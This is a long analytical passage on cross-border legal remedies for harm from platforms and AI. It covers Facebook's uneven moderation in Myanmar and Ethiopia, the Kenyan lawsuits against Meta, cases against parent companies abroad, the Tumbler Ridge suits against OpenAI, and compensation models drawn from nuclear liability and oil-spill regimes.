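In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the US financial regulator, Congress and 17 American news organisations. Facebook spent 87% of its budget for fighting misinformation on the United States, which had about 10% of its daily users, according to Ranking Digital Rights (2021), which grades technology companies on human rights. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites an internal summary from 2020 in which the American share of these efforts was 84%. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021) quotes a report in *The Atlantic* that 13% of staff hours went to the rest of the world. The accounts differ on whether the split was of money or hours, but in all of them the American share is between 84% and 87%.

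The 87% figure implies that Facebook spent about 60 times as much per user in the United States as elsewhere. The company replied that the numbers were incomplete because they left out the outside fact-checkers it paid, most of whom worked abroad. Including them would narrow the gap but could hardly close it, since Facebook would have had to spend almost nine times the whole American budget on them. Leaks are also a biased sample because, as Kissane points out in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, the disclosures the public sees are bound to be those that contradict the company's own statements.

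Facebook also ranked countries by how much protection they would get around elections. Platformer's *The tier list* describes the ranking that staff presented at the end of 2019, and Business Insider and The Rio Times give details of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" that monitored the network continuously |
| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | One step less |
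| Two | 22 others | No war rooms |
| Three | The rest of the world | Moderators removed a post only if they found it themselves, with extra help in a crisis |

The strength of a country's courts is a poor predictor of its tier. India and Brazil ranked above Germany, while Britain, France and Canada were outside the top eight. Iran was in the second-highest group, although its government blocks Facebook and American sanctions leave the company almost nothing to earn there. The number of users, upcoming elections and fear of foreign interference explain the rankings better.

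Language was a separate problem. Facebook relied on classifiers, programs that automatically flag suspicious posts, but had not deployed some of them in at-risk countries such as Ethiopia, according to the National Endowment for Democracy. KQED quotes an Associated Press finding that Facebook also had nobody who could speak most Arabic dialects. Arabic speakers include people in rich Gulf states, where advertising is valuable, so poverty alone doesn't explain the neglect.

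### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. Investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council conservatively estimated that 10,000 died. In 2018 they reported that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate in a country where most users thought of it as the internet, and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. They did not try to measure how much of the violence the posts had caused, but called for an independent study of the question.

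Facebook commissioned its own review from BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, and published it in November 2018. BSR also found that people had used the platform to spread hate and cause harm. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop them.

Reuters reported that in early 2015 Facebook had two reviewers who could speak Burmese. By November 2018 it had 99, for around 18 million users. No court had ordered the increase, so public criticism must have been the main cause, but the new reviewers came after the killings. Weak remedies also only partly explain the earlier shortage. Many people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a non-standard font that software built for ordinary Burmese text could not read properly, which made automatic detection harder.

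In December 2021 Rohingya refugees filed a class action against Meta in California for more than $150 billion, and lawyers in London sent the company a letter announcing a British claim. The American suit faced Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. The refugees asked the court to apply Myanmar's law instead. The suit also risked being too late, because California normally allows two years to sue for personal injury and the expulsions had begun more than four years earlier. Neither claim is known to have produced a payment.

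Refugees in the Bangladeshi camps had asked for far less. They wanted Facebook to pay for a $1 million education project, an amount Meta took in as revenue in less than five minutes in 2021. The company declined, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy.

### Ethiopia and the Kenyan ruling

War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. In October 2021 a viral Facebook post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, as Tigrayan and linked him to the party whose forces were fighting the government. On 3 November men followed him home from work and shot him dead.

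His son Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022, with Fisseha Tekle, a researcher who had received death threats, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional research group. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts and that the company was slow to remove them. They also put the argument that developers offload risk onto other countries in constitutional terms. They say that Meta discriminates against Africans by treating users in some other countries better, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). They want more moderators who know the region's languages and a fund for victims. allAfrica puts the fund at $2.4 billion, while Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* gives $1.6 billion.

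Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered in Kenya, and that its terms of service sent such disputes to the United States. On 3 April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected both arguments. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the decisive fact was that a moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the family sued. Sama, the contractor that ran the centre, stopped the work three months later.

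The ruling took almost 28 months and settled only whether the court could hear the case. The judge sent the case to the Chief Justice to appoint a larger bench, and Meta sought permission to appeal. In November 2026, five years after the killing, the two sides were still arguing over whether the family could add new evidence. No court has decided whether Facebook contributed to Meareg Amare's death. A link will be hard to prove, since the men who shot him might have found him without Facebook.

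Gathimba attributes some of Facebook's conduct in Ethiopia to its business model, saying the company preferred "soft actions", such as showing a post to fewer people, over removing it because removals could reduce the engagement its advertising depends on. Meta says its rules ban hate speech and incitement, and that it employs people with local knowledge. If Gathimba is right, Facebook would have had the same motive in countries with strong courts.

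### The moderators' own cases

The people who reviewed posts in Nairobi have also sued Meta, and their cases have gone slightly further than Meareg's.

| Claimants | Filed | Courts confirm Meta can be sued | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung, a former moderator | May 2022 | February 2023, upheld on appeal in September 2024 | Ruling postponed, February 2026 |
| 183 dismissed moderators | March 2023 | April 2023, upheld on appeal in September 2024 | Ruling postponed, February 2026 |
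| Meareg, Tekle and the Katiba Institute | December 2022 | April 2025 | Dispute over new evidence, November 2026 |

Sama recruited Motaung from South Africa in 2019. He says the company's advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and never mentioned disturbing material. Doctors later diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder. Sama dismissed him after he tried to form a union, but says the reason was that he bullied colleagues, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. Meta says it never employed him.

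The 183 moderators lost their jobs when Sama closed the centre in early 2023. They say Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. A judge held that Meta was their true employer, partly because they used Facebook's software for their work, and ordered psychiatric care for them. Mediation then failed. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, told reporters that Meta kept asking for extensions to buy time. A speaker quoted by Tech Policy Press said Meta and Sama had disobeyed interim orders on pay and redundancies, but in December 2023 the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

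American moderators got a remedy much faster. One of them sued Facebook in California in September 2018, and in May 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million to 11,250 people and to improve their counselling. That averages about $4,600 each before lawyers' fees. The Kenyan claimants have waited more than twice as long without a trial. But they are asking for $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each, and a company would resist a claim of that size in any country.

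Jurisdiction in the Meareg case rested on the Nairobi centre, which gives a company that wants to stay out of Kenyan courts a reason to employ nobody in Kenya. This incentive is perverse because people who know the region's languages and politics are one of the safeguards the claimants want. Some moderation of African posts did move out of Kenya. In April 2025 *The Guardian* found Majorel's moderators for Meta working in Accra, where lawyers were already preparing more claims. But Meta may have just followed its contractor, and moving to Ghana would do little to avoid lawsuits if Ghanaian courts take the same view as Kenyan ones.

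In April 2026 Meta ended its remaining business with Sama, and 1,108 people were due to lose their jobs. Jacobin's *Big Tech’s Cross-Border Abuses Demand an International Response* presents this as a withdrawal from a country whose courts had begun to hold Meta responsible. The Associated Press (2026) confirms the layoffs but reports that Sama had already stopped moderating for Meta and was labelling data for its AI, which makes that reading harder to accept. Meta said that Sama had not met its standards, Africanews (2026) reported. The timing points more to a scandal over Meta's smart glasses than to the courts. Meta ended the contract almost four years after Motaung sued, but about seven weeks after two Swedish newspapers revealed in late February that contractors in Kenya were watching intimate footage from the glasses, including people undressing, according to Fortune (2026).

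Host governments can also weaken remedies. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, asked for compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of the outsourcing industry.

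### Law or advertising revenue?

Ethiopians have weak remedies against Meta and also bring it very little revenue. In the second quarter of 2021, Facebook's revenue per monthly user was about $53 in the US and Canada, $17 in Europe, $4 in Asia and the Pacific and $3 in the rest of the world. The Logic (2021) notes that nearly half of its revenue came from the US and Canada, while almost three quarters of its daily users lived outside the US, Canada and Europe. In the earlier inequality, weak law lowers p, the chance of having to pay, and low revenue lowers r, the business Meta loses with each harm. Either effect could leave Amharic with too few moderators.

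The chance of having to pay damages does not explain the American figures well. Section 230 made it very unlikely that Facebook would pay damages for misinformation even at home, yet the company spent most of the money there. Revenue explains more of the gap but not all of it, since an American user brought in roughly eight or nine times as much as a user elsewhere and received about 60 times the spending. Politics probably explains much of the rest. Congress and the American press had been criticising Facebook since the 2016 election, and another election was due in 2020.

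The effect of law is easier to see where the law changed and revenue stayed much the same. In 2017 Germany passed its Network Enforcement Act, which required large networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and allowed fines of up to €50 million. Facebook opened a second German moderation centre in Essen that autumn and soon had about 1,200 people at the two sites. A British parliamentary committee reported that one in six of Facebook's moderators worked in Germany, which had under 2% of its users, and took this as practical evidence that legislation can work.

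That overstates the effect, because some staff in Berlin reviewed posts in other languages and the centre there was older than the law. But German advertising didn't suddenly become more valuable in 2017, so the law is the best explanation for the Essen centre. Austrians presumably benefited too, since they also post in German.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each EU language. X's first report, in late 2023, listed 81 for German, 52 for French, 20 for Spanish, two for Italian and one for Polish. Germany is a bigger advertising market than Italy, but nowhere near 40 times bigger, and the Act covered both countries equally. Germany's older law may explain part of that gap, but it can't explain why X had ten times as many moderators for Spanish as for Italian. X also needs Spanish speakers for Latin America, though. Italy has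 59 million people, and X's two Italian moderators show that a strict new law does not quickly lead to more staff.

Fraudulent advertising is the most direct evidence of how Meta weighs legal risk. Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, obtained documents in which the company projected that about 10% of its annual revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It earned about $7 billion a year from ads that showed clear signs of fraud, and expected fines of up to $1 billion. Meta called the documents selective and the 10% estimate too broad. The inequality describes this comparison of fines with revenue, but Meta made the comparison for the whole world, including Americans.

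Reuters later reported that scam advertising fell sharply in Taiwan after the government made platforms verify who was paying for advertisements and threatened them with fines. Some of the scam advertising moved to users in other countries. The law did not make Taiwan's users more valuable to advertisers, so revenue can't explain the change. Meta already had a safeguard that worked but did not apply it everywhere, because checking every advertiser would have been expensive and lost it customers. This is the strongest evidence in platform moderation that a company protects people better where the law requires it. But some rich countries with good courts also lacked such a law, so protection depended on a specific rule backed by fines and had little to do with whether victims could sue.

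Meta, however, ended outside fact-checking in the United States first. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced the change in January 2025, and it took effect that April. Meta kept outside fact-checkers elsewhere for the time being, including in African countries where no law required them. Neither weak remedies nor low revenue explains why Americans lost this safeguard first. Zuckerberg said he wanted to reduce censorship and work with President Trump, which suggests that domestic politics mattered more than remedies or revenue. At the same time, Meta relaxed its rules on what users may say about immigration and gender, and that change applied abroad too.

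Threats from other companies can matter as much as laws. In 2019 Apple threatened to remove Facebook and Instagram from its app store because people were using them to trade domestic workers in the Middle East. Facebook had known about the trade, and it acted quickly once it stood to lose its iPhone users, even though the victims' chance of winning compensation had not changed.

The earlier Estonian test would also work for moderation, with Gulf Arabic as the comparison, because the Gulf states have wealthy users who would struggle to sue Meta. More moderators per user for Estonian would suggest that the law drives staffing, while fewer would suggest that revenue does. Researchers have only half the data they need, because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on Estonian but not on Gulf Arabic, Amharic or Tigrinya. If the Meareg case reaches trial, the Kenyan judges could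 order Meta to disclose how many people reviewed posts in Ethiopia's languages during the war and how it chose that number.

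## Could better access to courts close the gap?

Meareg Amare's family waited 28 months for a Kenyan judge to decide that the court could hear their case against Meta. Most proposals for better access to courts would shorten or remove one such step. But a claim has to get through every step, so the chances multiply. In the earlier example, five steps with a 50% chance each gave a p of about 3%. Making one step certain would double p to about 6%, still below the 10% at which the company in the chatbot example adds its safeguard. Making two steps certain would raise p to 12.5%, and the company would add the safeguard.

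### A representative in the host country

Some laws require a foreign company to appoint a local person or firm to deal with the authorities, so that regulators do not have to serve papers abroad. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a model there. The representative keeps the technical documentation, and the EU's AI Office can question the representative instead of the developer. The Act exempts free, openly licensed models unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

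The rule helps officials more than victims. European privacy law has required similar representatives since 2018, and in *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021) the English High Court ruled that a claimant could not sue a representative for the foreign company's breach. A company can also ignore such a rule. Italy and Greece ordered Clearview to appoint a representative in 2022, and nothing suggests that it did.

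South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), it covers AI systems abroad that affect Korean users. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says that foreign companies without a Korean office may need a representative if they had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea.

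The penalties under South Korea's AI law are small. A company that fails to label AI-generated content properly faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,400), according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. That is 0.003% of the revenue threshold. The ministry will also delay most fines for at least a year, except in cases such as loss of life. OpenAI has appointed a Korean representative, but it did so under the country's privacy law, as Son reported for DigitalToday. That law allows fines of several percent of turnover, which gives a company much more reason to respond to the regulator.

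A state can put pressure on a company that refuses to have a local representative, as Brazil did with X. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, saying that a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, had threatened its representative with arrest in a dispute over orders to suspend user accounts. Moraes blocked X across the country and took about $3 million from bank accounts belonging to X and to Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet company. X appointed a new representative, paid its fines and returned in October.

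Governments can abuse their power over a company's local representatives. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' Russian employees. Victims most need a local representative where the courts are weak, but weak courts are the least likely to protect that representative from the government.

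### Suing the parent company at home

A claim in the company's home country can overcome two obstacles, because the court there has jurisdiction over the company and can reach its money. British and Canadian courts have let several such claims proceed against mining and oil companies over what their foreign subsidiaries did.

| Case | Claimants and year filed | Ruling that let it proceed | Result |
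|---|---|---|---|
| *Vedanta v Lungowe* | Zambian villagers, over pollution from a copper mine, 2015 | UK Supreme Court, 2019 | Settled in 2021 for an undisclosed sum |
| *Okpabi v Shell* | Nigerian communities, over oil spills, 2015 | UK Supreme Court, 2021 | Trial due in 2027 |
| *Nevsun v Araya* | Eritrean refugees, over forced labour at a mine, 2014 | Supreme Court of Canada, 2020 | Settled in 2020 for an undisclosed sum |
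| *Município de Mariana v BHP* | Brazilians, over a dam collapse, 2018 | English Court of Appeal, 2022 | BHP liable; damages trial due in April 2027 |

In *Vedanta*, the UK Supreme Court thought Zambia was the natural place for the trial, but it let the villagers sue in London because they could not have paid for such a case at home or found lawyers there with enough experience to run it. American judges applying *forum non conveniens* usually give a plaintiff's poverty much less weight. In *Nevsun*, Canadian judges allowed the refugees to rely on international law in a claim against a company.

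The United States has instead narrowed access to its courts. On 23 June 2026 its Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco v. Doe*, the case about American surveillance technology in China, that judges may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. The only claims left are for piracy, violations of safe conduct and offences against ambassadors, according to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*. Three weeks later CACI (2026), a military contractor, cited the ruling in asking an appeals court to throw out a judgment against it. A jury had awarded $42 million to three Iraqis over their abuse at Abu Ghraib prison.

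Scheffer, who supported the claimants in *Cisco*, writes in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that only 52 of 300 suits under the statute had succeeded by 2022. He notes that claims in state courts and abroad remain possible. But companies had sometimes paid millions to settle cases they would probably have won, and White & Case expects those payments to fall.

The Mariana case is the largest of the four in the table. The dam, owned by a joint venture between BHP and the Brazilian company Vale, collapsed in November 2015 and killed 19 people. The High Court threw out the English claims in 2020, but the Court of Appeal revived them because suing in Brazil would in practice have stifled access to justice, according to the law firm King & Spalding. In November 2025 the High Court found BHP liable under Brazilian law. In May the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission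 to appeal (Reuters, 2026).

BHP did not run the dam itself, but Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* lists other factors the court considered, including whether BHP controlled the activity, helped to create the risk, and financed and profited from the activity. This reasoning could help someone harmed by a local deployer's product, though the woman in Accra doesn't need it because the company that built her chatbot also supplies it to her. A developer that hosts the model behind a clinic's app, charges for each use and can cut the app off would meet several of these tests. Meta would meet few of them for a Llama model that the clinic had downloaded. This is only an analogy, since the court was applying Brazilian environmental law, but English law also looks at how far a parent company intervened in its subsidiary's operations.

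Squire Patton Boggs (2025), another law firm, told companies to respond to the ruling with clear oversight and better risk management. A company could also keep its subsidiaries and deployers at a distance, since its liability depends on its control over them.

Few people harmed by AI could sue in the English courts. The parent companies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, so the obvious defendant would be Google DeepMind, which is based in London. When the Mariana claimants filed, EU rules stopped BHP's British company from arguing that the case belonged in Brazil. British companies can now make that argument, though Linklaters notes that it failed for Dyson in 2024.

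### Who gains from a very large lawsuit?

Critics of cross-border litigation say that it attracts lawyers and investors looking for profit, and they can point to the costs of the Mariana case. The claimants' costs up to the end of the first trial were £189 million, compared with BHP's £125 million. O'Farrell (2026), in *Município de Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd*, called them "extraordinarily high". The claimants' lawyers had spent £44 million on walk-in centres and call centres alone. O'Farrell still ordered BHP to pay 90% of the reasonable costs of the first trial, which she defined much more narrowly than the claimants had.

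Two investment funds then backed rival law firms for control of the £36 billion suit (de Paoli and Trivedi, 2026, *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation*). In September, a committee representing the claimants tried to change firms. The High Court ruled that only the individual clients, about 400,000 of them, could do that, and the Court of Appeal has agreed to hear a challenge (Rose, 2026, *Fight for control of Mariana Dam litigation heads to Court of Appeal*). Meanwhile, BHP said that about 240,000 claimants had accepted compensation in Brazil and would drop out (The Northern Miner, *BHP loses bid to appeal Brazil dam disaster ruling*).

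The quarrel reflects badly on these suits, but the claim isn't baseless, since a judge has found BHP liable. England's rule that the loser usually pays the winner's costs also makes weak claims expensive to bring. For AI victims, the greater problem may be that their cases are too small for anyone to take on. The 40 victims in the chatbot example lost $20 million in total, less than a tenth of what the Mariana claimants spent to get a ruling on liability.

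### Canadian victims in a Californian court

Foreign victims are testing this route in California's courts against a frontier developer, OpenAI. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had already banned the shooter's ChatGPT account because of its contents, but the shooter had opened another. Survivors and families say the company was negligent for not warning the police. They want damages and a court order making OpenAI change its safety practices, including when it refers users to the police. One plaintiff dropped a Canadian lawsuit to sue in California, according to The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026).

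CHCH's *Victims of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting suing OpenAI and founder* reported that their lawyers chose California partly because awards are higher there. Canada caps compensation for pain and suffering. The cap was set at C$100,000 in 1978 and, with inflation, is now more than C$400,000. One of the lawyers told Global News that a Canadian court could not deter "a company of this size". By this reasoning, even a victim from a country with good courts may need to sue in an American court to affect what the company does.

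In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia because the witnesses, records and public policy questions were there. It said the province's courts and jurors were "best suited" to decide them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Three days later British Columbia's government announced that it was suing in California too. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Less than three months after that, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the chats over the company's objections (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

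OpenAI was making the opposite argument in Ontario, where Canadian news publishers are suing it for training ChatGPT on their articles. It wanted that case moved to the United States, and the province's Court of Appeal refused in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The two positions can be reconciled, since the shooting happened in Canada and OpenAI says the training did not, but in both cases the company tried to move the Canadians out of the court they had chosen.

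The California judge has apparently not yet decided whether the Tumbler Ridge shooting cases belong in Canada. OpenAI has also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with AI as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). No Canadian judge would apply the First Amendment, so suing in a developer's home country can expose plaintiffs to new defences as well as giving them advantages.

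The families' case depends on OpenAI having noticed the shooter's messages. If the families win on that basis, AI companies could also have a reason to monitor messages less closely, unless the law requires monitoring.

### Easier proof in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes claims easier to win because victims need not prove negligence. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive covers cloud software, but it applies only to products that go on sale after the December 2026 deadline.

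A court can order the company to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company cannot limit this liability by contract, so a cap in its terms of use would not apply.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the firm that stores and ships the product is liable. Sellers and some online marketplaces can be liable too if they don't name one of these companies within a month. A chatbot has no importer or warehouse, so the representative matters most. The directive defines a representative as anyone in the EU with the manufacturer's written mandate for certain tasks, which seems broad enough to include a representative under the AI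 Act. The victim would then have a local defendant to sue, which the English court did not allow in *Rondon*. But many representatives are small service firms, and one without insurance could not pay thousands of victims, as TÜV had to after the PIP scandal.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It would not cover Hood's damaged reputation. It also does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though a column had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice about medicines is no different. That argument seems weak, because the software itself produced the advice, but a court will have to decide.

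In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. This would have helped people with complaints such as discrimination, which the Product Liability Directive leaves out. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

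Tran thinks both proposals show that lawmakers recognise how hard it is to prove that AI caused harm, but notes that the debate has stayed mostly within national systems. The woman in Accra would gain little from either directive, because even if she sued a developer's Irish subsidiary, an Irish court would normally apply Ghanaian law to an injury in Ghana.

### Making judgments count abroad

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention is meant to fix the last step, collecting the money, by having its members enforce one another's civil judgments if these meet certain conditions. It took effect between the EU and Ukraine in September 2023, and Uruguay, the UK and a few small European states have since joined. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, and none of the early members is African.

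American membership would have limited effect. The convention excludes defamation, privacy and government fines, so it would not have helped Hood or the regulators that fined Clearview. For physical injuries, it mainly covers cases where the act that directly caused the harm took place in the court's country. The woman in Accra was harmed in Ghana, but the developer built and tested the chatbot in California. She would still have to rely on California's own rules unless judges treated the chatbot's answer as an act in Ghana, or the developer had a branch there or accepted the court's jurisdiction.

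Courts also need to be able to reject bad judgments. In the 1990s Ecuadorian villagers sued the American oil company Texaco in New York over pollution, and Texaco persuaded the courts there to send the case to Ecuador. In 2011 an Ecuadorian judge ordered Chevron, which had bought Texaco, to pay billions of dollars. Three years later a New York judge found that the villagers' lawyers had won by fraud, including bribery, and barred them from collecting in the United States. Chevron has not paid the judgment. A developer would cite this case against any proposal to enforce foreign judgments automatically.

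Rules on which country's law applies affect an earlier step, whether the victim wins the case. By default, the EU applies the law of the place where the damage occurs. Pathak would replace territory with "demonstrable control", making whoever controlled the system responsible. In his deepfake example, the Indian who made the picture and the Chinese platform that hosted the model would probably be held responsible first, since either could have stopped it. The American company that trained the model might have had no control by then.

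Pathak presents this as more practical than a global treaty, and it resembles the reasoning in the Mariana case. It would spare victims some of the argument over who is responsible. But no country has adopted it, and several would have to apply the same test before a victim could predict the result. A finding that OpenAI controlled a chatbot would not make the company's assets any easier to reach from Ghana. The test would also favour developers that publish their weights, since they give up control on release.

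### Access to the market as pressure

A government can avoid most of these steps by making market access depend on how a company treats the country's people. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines won promises of new safeguards within weeks by blocking Grok. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that countries that mainly use AI, which they call deployer states, have more power than they seem to. These countries can police the local businesses that build on foreign models, because there are many such businesses and none is likely to dominate the regulator. Only a handful of governments can enforce rules on foreign developers without help, so the rest should cooperate.

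Hacker and colleagues recommend working through international standards bodies, where each country usually has one vote. The EU's AI Act presumes that companies following recognised standards comply with the law. A group of smaller countries could therefore influence what a developer must do to sell in Europe.

The advice on local businesses doesn't apply well to ChatGPT, because OpenAI serves people in Ghana directly. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule for deployers alone can also make a product less safe. The case for cooperation between countries is stronger. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $20 million a year, and it earns a profit of $2 million a year in each of 15 countries. If only one country demands the safeguard, the developer will leave. If all 15 demand it and would otherwise block the product, the developer would lose $30 million a year by refusing, so it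 will comply. But each government would prefer to keep the service running while the others hold out. EU members avoid this problem because one law binds them all.

The threat to leave is sometimes real. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, a rich country of about 40 million people, since August 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a new law. The threat can also be a bluff. In 2025, after Nigerian regulators had fined Meta about $290 million, the company told a court that it might have to close Facebook and Instagram there, but it later settled one of the cases and kept both services running. Ghana could not count on the same result because it has far fewer people than Nigeria.

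A developer's government may also retaliate. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The next month he announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly because of Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. A country that depends on exports to the United States could lose far more from such a tariff than its citizens would gain from a safer chatbot. But the US government would find it harder to portray a compensation claim for a hospital stay as an attack on American business, because Americans bring the same kind of claim against the same companies at home.

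## Could a fund, a treaty or a duty to warn do better?

Under any court reform, the woman in Accra would still have to win a lawsuit to recover her $20,000 loss. A no-fault fund would pay her without a lawsuit or proof that anyone was at fault. She would only need to show that the chatbot's answer had harmed her.

Tran's paper on liability for cross-border AI harm compares several funds and treaties that could serve as models. It sorts risks by how complex they are and how long the response takes, a scheme from the political scientist Louis Pauly.

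| | Quick response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One person's injury or damaged reputation. Private insurers can cover it. | A nuclear accident. Insurers cover part and governments the rest. |
| Complex | A financial crash, or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Governments have to act together fast. | Environmental damage, or bias that builds up over years. Nobody has a strong reason to pay. |

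The woman in Accra has the simplest kind of claim, but a single AI model can cause harms of all four kinds.

Tran draws four design principles from the comparison and finds a drawback in each. Strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, suits systems that nobody can fully explain, but it may be unfair and deter innovation. Pooled funds help when victims cannot tell who harmed them, but they need enough capital and may leave the public subsidising private profits. Channelling, which sends every claim to one company, avoids arguments over who is responsible but could ruin a small firm. Sharing the cost between countries would cover larger losses, but only if rival governments could agree to it.

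Tran does not propose a specific institution, mainly because the United States and China are competing over AI and have little reason to accept common liability rules. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and which company in a long supply chain should pay.

### One operator, one cap, one court

In the 1950s American companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to buy private insurance and promised government money for claims above that coverage. A pool has since replaced most of the government's share, and all reactor owners must pay into it after a serious accident at any plant. The insurance and the pool together total about $16 billion.

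European countries agreed on similar rules in the Paris Convention of 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 made them available to the rest of the world. Under both, a nuclear plant's operator must carry insurance and pay for an accident even if a supplier caused it, and victims do not have to prove negligence. Normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, and other member countries must enforce those courts' rulings. Foreign victims covered by the convention have the same rights as local ones.

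Tran describes three layers of money under the Paris Convention and the Brussels agreement that supplements it:

| Who pays | Minimum amount |
|---|---|
| The operator, through private insurance | €700 million |
| The country where the plant stands | €500 million |
| The member countries together | €300 million |

The total of €1.5 billion would cover only a small part of the damage from a major disaster. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid more than 10 trillion yen since the 2011 accident, over 30 times as much. Claims also have deadlines, which under the updated rules are generally ten years for property damage and 30 years for injuries. The deadline for injuries is longer because radiation can take decades to cause illness.

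No major accident has tested either convention, because the countries where the worst accidents happened had not joined. The Soviet Union paid foreign victims of Chernobyl nothing. The closest comparison is the American system's response to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, but the last lawsuits did not end until 2003. By then, insurers had spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs.

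An AI treaty could copy the rule that one company is liable for all the harm, which would settle the arguments between developers and deployers over who is responsible. Choosing the court would be harder, because a nuclear accident usually happens in the operator's own country, whereas the chatbot harmed the woman in Ghana and its developer is in California. If the treaty chose Ghana's courts, the United States would have to agree to enforce their rulings. If it chose California's, judges there would have to hear her case rather than dismiss it, and somebody would have to pay her lawyer.

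AI developers also have less reason than reactor companies to accept the bargain. The nuclear industry accepted strict liability in return for a cap on that liability and the insurance it needed to build reactors. AI developers have launched products worldwide without either. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, belong to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, although the United States has joined a 1997 treaty based on the same principles.

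Oil shipping offers a simpler way to raise the money. When a tanker spills oil, its owner pays first, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. The limit does not apply if the owner caused the spill deliberately or recklessly. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds then pay further claims, up to a second limit. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance the funds in proportion to the amount they receive. The funds collect most of the money after a spill, so they can set contributions to match the claims. The United States did not join and has its own fund.

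### The vaccine fund that hardly anyone used

COVAX, an international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines, set up the first no-fault fund for vaccine injuries in multiple countries. It covered 92 low- and middle-income economies. Vaccine makers had insisted that governments protect them against the cost of lawsuits. Gavi's *The COVAX No Fault Compensation Programme* (2021) explains that poorer countries could not easily carry that risk. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for those countries, helped develop the fund with the World Health Organization (WHO).

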